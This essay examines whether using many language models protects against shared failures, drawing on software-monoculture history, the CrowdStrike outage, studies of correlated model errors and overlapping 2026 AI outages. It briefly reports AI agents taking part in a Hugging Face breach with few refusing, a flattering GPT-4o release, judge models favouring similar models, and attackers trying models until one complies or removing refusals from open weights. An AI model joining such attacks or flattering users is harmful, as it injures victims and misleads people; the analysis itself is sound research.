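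## Do many models fail independently? Outages and experiments on shared errors

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, and few of them refused. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses the breach to illustrate how near-identical agents can fail together. Huang's answer to this danger was to have many models instead of one. That protects people only if the models fail at different times or in different ways, and several teams have measured how often they do.

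### From Windows worms to the CrowdStrike outage

The argument is older than language models. In *CyberInsecurity*, seven security experts (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that society had become too dependent on Microsoft Windows, which made up 94 percent of the operating systems sold to American consumers in 2002. They pointed to worms such as Slammer, malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. These worms spread quickly because nearly every machine they reached had the same flaws. The experts compared this to a monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy the only crop. Geer later wrote in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word for software, in 1997.

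Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity. Redundancy means keeping spares, which protects against random faults such as a broken disk but not against a worm that can enter every spare. Diversity means using different kinds of system, so that one attack can't work on them all.

Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after co-writing *CyberInsecurity*. The trade association that published it had warned against Microsoft's dominance for years. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Geer felt vindicated when Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to better resist worms. A single supplier can therefore add some diversity if it varies the part of the product that attackers rely on.

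A monoculture can also fail without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't download the repair, so staff had to fix them by hand. Spare computers with the same software crashed too, while Macs and Linux machines kept working.

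CrowdStrike broke so many computers because it could update them all at once. Anthropic used the same kind of central control to repair Fable 5 for every customer. A closed developer can deliver a mistake just as quickly, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o.

### A shared tool on an ordinary day

The harm in these examples comes from something going wrong, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can do harm even when everything works as intended.

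They imagined two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the best remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, their lists are identical, so the second firm has to hire the second candidate on the list, even if the algorithm ranked that person too highly by mistake. If the firms rank the candidates separately, the second firm's list may not contain the same mistake.

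Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under two fairly natural conditions, two firms that both switch from their staff's judgment to a more accurate algorithm can together hire worse people. Such an algorithm exists for any level of staff accuracy, and each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does. The effect disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking would give the firms the two best candidates.

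*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest loss that monoculture could cause in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Neither model covers security, where a shared failure could cause much larger losses.

### Three models and a shared cause

Suppose a hospital can use any of three models, and each fails 5 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3 percent.

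Now suppose that a fifth of each model's failures come from a shared cause that occurs 1 percent of the time and makes all three fail at once. To keep an overall failure rate of 5 percent, each model must fail independently about 4.04 percent of the remaining time. The probability that all three fail is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404³, or about 0.01.

| Event | Independent failures | One fifth of failures shared |
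|---|---|---|
| A given model fails | 5% | 5% |
| At least one of three fails | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| At least two of three fail | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| All three fail | 0.0125% | 1.0% |

The shared cause makes a total failure about 80 times as likely, even though it accounts for only a fifth of each model's failures. Adding more models barely helps, because even ten models with this shared cause would all fail together 1 percent of the time, whereas ten independent models would almost never do so. The hospital is still better off with three models than with one, because its chance of having no working model falls from 5 percent to 1 percent.

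More models reduce the risk when harm requires all of them to fail. This applies to backup services and to the search for software flaws, where attackers can exploit a flaw unnoticed only if every defender's model misses it.

More models increase the risk when a single failure is enough to cause harm, as with misuse. Someone who wants help with an attack can try one model after another until one complies. With ten independent models that each have a 5 percent chance of complying, the attacker has about a 40 percent chance of finding help. Real attackers can improve those odds by using published tests to find the models that refuse least, or by removing the refusals from an open-weight model. But the added risk levels off once criminals can download one capable model without safeguards. A second model of the same ability gives them little more, though it may still give defenders a useful alternative.

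Some harm grows with the number of people affected at once. A city, for example, can cope better with losing a system in a third of its hospitals than in all of them. If everyone uses one model, there is a 5 percent chance that everyone is affected at once. If three models each serve a third of the users, the average number affected is the same, but everyone is much less likely to be affected at once.

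### How often models give the same wrong answer

How much this protects people depends on how many failures real models share. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests.

On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the other leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. When two models were both wrong there, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for random choices.

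Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Comparing pairs of models is therefore more useful. On the leaderboard with 71 models, agreement rose by only about two percentage points if both models came from the same company, but by 13.5 points if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. So a customer who buys the best model from each of two companies may get less variety than one who buys a good model and a mediocre one.

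Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random. Some applicants are unsuitable and should do badly everywhere, so not all of this is error. But a suitable applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to get an interview elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

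Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82 percent of them even if their mistakes are independent. The measure takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

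If the two models actually agreed on 91 percent of the questions, κ would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

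Similar mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another. Nine models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, though the Llama model was more accurate.

Both teams relied on multiple-choice tests, and most of the models they studied are now old. A few newer results suggest the opposite. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini performed best on 62 tasks, and their errors were almost uncorrelated, at 0.12 on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall together. A group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. Good models therefore don't necessarily make similar errors, and a customer can't tell from a ranking whether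 two of them do.

### When every model is wrong

A hospital with several backup models needs to know how often all its models fail at once, which can't be calculated from the correlations between pairs alone. For example, three models might each fail half the time, with each pair failing together a quarter of the time, as independent models would. With these same rates, all three never fail together if the number of failures is always even, but they do so a quarter of the time if it is always odd.

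Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted the problems that every model got wrong. He gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3 percent. Chen's explanation is the same as in the hospital example: a few problems cause every model to fail, and adding more models doesn't remove those problems.

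Seventeen is a small number, and the result depended on the kind of question. On every one of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen asked 79 of the same questions without answer options, as in most real work, every model failed on the same 10. With four options and dozens of models, at least one will probably guess correctly, which makes the group look more diverse than it is.

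A group can also look bigger than it is. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, about twice as high as in the hospital example. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

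effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more similar judges could never raise Kohli's total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong on about one item in eleven.

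Some of these items were ambiguous, and people disagreed about them too, so a few of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. That doesn't make the panel more diverse. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to between four and almost six independent votes, depending on the dataset.

Errors are even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by Kohli's formula. Correlations between human forecasters are usually between 0.1 and 0.3, though that range comes from an earlier study with different questions.

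### Choosing models that differ

Customers who want variety usually buy from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps when two models check the same claims. The dangerous case is a false claim that both accept, because nothing then alerts the user. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate at which both accept one is:

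p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first part is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second comes from shared errors. If each model accepts a fifth of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 9.8 percent of them. If the user replaces one model with an equally accurate one from another family and the correlation falls to 0.26, both accept 8.2 percent. If the user instead keeps the correlation at 0.36 but finds two models that accept only 15 percent of false claims, both accept 6.8 percent, so this modest gain in accuracy reduces joint errors more than the change of family does.

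Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the models' judgements, shared acceptance rose slightly.

Both of those methods measured the models' internal activity, which requires access to the weights. Reading internal activity instead of written answers cut the rate at which two models accepted the same false claim from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. White-box access helped by improving accuracy, but the errors were at least as correlated as before.

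Tieman and Markou had more success by choosing models based on how they behave instead of who made them. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs, much as a zip program would. Two answers with similar structure take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. After removing the effects of length and of which characters the answers contained, they used the results to measure how differently two models write.

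On all ten sets of test questions, pairs of models that scored as more different shared fewer wrong answers, though the connection was modest. Once structural differences were taken into account, differences in what the answers meant didn't predict how many wrong answers a pair shared. Tieman and Markou then picked the 200 most varied groups of five models from roughly 500,000 possible groups. When at least three of the five had to agree on an answer, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups, and slightly more correct ones.

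An improvement of a tenth is useful, especially since the method needs only ordinary accounts and works on closed models too, but it is much smaller than the improvement that independent failures would bring. These experiments also measured only wrong answers on tests. Two models that miss the same mathematics problem may still be vulnerable to different jailbreaks, and someone would have to test that separately.

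### Where shared mistakes come from

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a false claim that appears on thousands of websites can reach all of them. Distillation can copy mistakes more directly, because a model trained on another's answers is also trained on the wrong ones. If Moonshot did distil an Anthropic model, as US officials allege, a company that keeps Kimi as a backup for Claude may have less protection against shared errors than it would expect from two suppliers on different continents.

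Models built on the same base agree even more often when they are wrong. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one of which adds image recognition to an earlier language model, gave the same answer on 97 percent of the questions they both got wrong. Outsiders can't always tell that two models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, so a customer who wanted variety could easily have bought both.

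Models that share hardware can also fail together. If a data centre loses power, every model running there stops, however differently the developers trained them.

### Variety or copies?

Kapoor and colleagues expected customised copies of a model to become less alike, while Tse and colleagues warned that they would inherit the same flaws. The leaderboard with 349 models, all of them open, partly tests this. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about eight percentage points more often if they had the same basic architecture. Inherited flaws are therefore measurable, but they add to a much larger overlap between models with no obvious connection.

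Customising a model also mainly changes the behaviour that the developer targets. Perplexity, for example, modified DeepSeek-R1 to remove political censorship. Many businesses could each customise R1 to answer customers in a different style, and their versions could still make the same programming mistakes. Nobody seems to know how many of the open models in use descend from the same few originals.

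It is also unclear whether publishing weights increases the number of original models. A small laboratory can learn from a published model and then train its own. But a good free model gives companies less reason to pay for training a new one, so publication could reduce the number of original models even as copies multiply.

Open weights let different organizations run the same model. A company with its own copy of GLM-5.2 can keep working when Z.ai's servers fail, and an update that breaks one copy needn't break the others. But the company still shares the model's mistakes with everyone else who runs it. Huang's argument about a single source of failure is therefore much stronger for outages than for errors.

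### Outages in 2026

Many outages affect only one company. On 14 July, OpenAI accidentally sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its capacity, and some users couldn't load the site for about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). A user with an account at another company could have switched to that service.

OpenAI traced its 23 July outage to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic in one region. The provider's automatic defences against attack then caused a second wave of disruption, and the problems lasted almost seven hours. Switching to another model would have helped only if that model didn't depend on the same provider in the same region.

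On the morning of 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once. SpaceXAI's Grok failed first, at 6:30 a.m. Pacific time, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* put its outage at three hours and 37 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that OpenAI's first problem began at about 7:43 and ended about half an hour later, and that Anthropic's was over by 9:16.

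Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic is a likely candidate because in May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis with the computing power of about 276,000 Nvidia H100 processors, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). If Colossus 1 was the centre that failed, two competing models went down because they depended on one building. But Anthropic said only that it had an infrastructure problem, and ITPro notes that Anthropic also gets computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

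OpenAI attributed its failure to a routing error. Some people on X suggested that users of Grok and Claude had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but this is unconfirmed, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the companies identified no common cause. Overload is still a real weakness of backups, because two services that share no equipment can fail together if the second can't handle the first one's customers.

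Press reports give little information about how much downtime people avoided by switching services. After an earlier ChatGPT outage, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reported more activity at Claude, Gemini and Copilot but gave no figures. A rough calculation suggests that switching can avoid many hours of downtime even when some failures are shared. A service that is down 1 percent of the time is unavailable for about 88 hours a year. If a company also had a second service that was equally reliable and failed independently, it would be without both for only about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime came from a shared cause, it would be without both for about nine and a half hours, still 78 hours less than with one service.

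This assumes the company can switch immediately, which is hard if it must approve each model in advance. The calculation also leaves out long interruptions such as the suspension of Fable 5. A second American supplier would have helped then, but might not if a later government order covered several companies.

On 3 September, someone with a tested open-weight model on their own machines could have kept working through all three outages. Those machines would sometimes fail too, perhaps more often than Anthropic's, but would be unlikely to fail at the same time.
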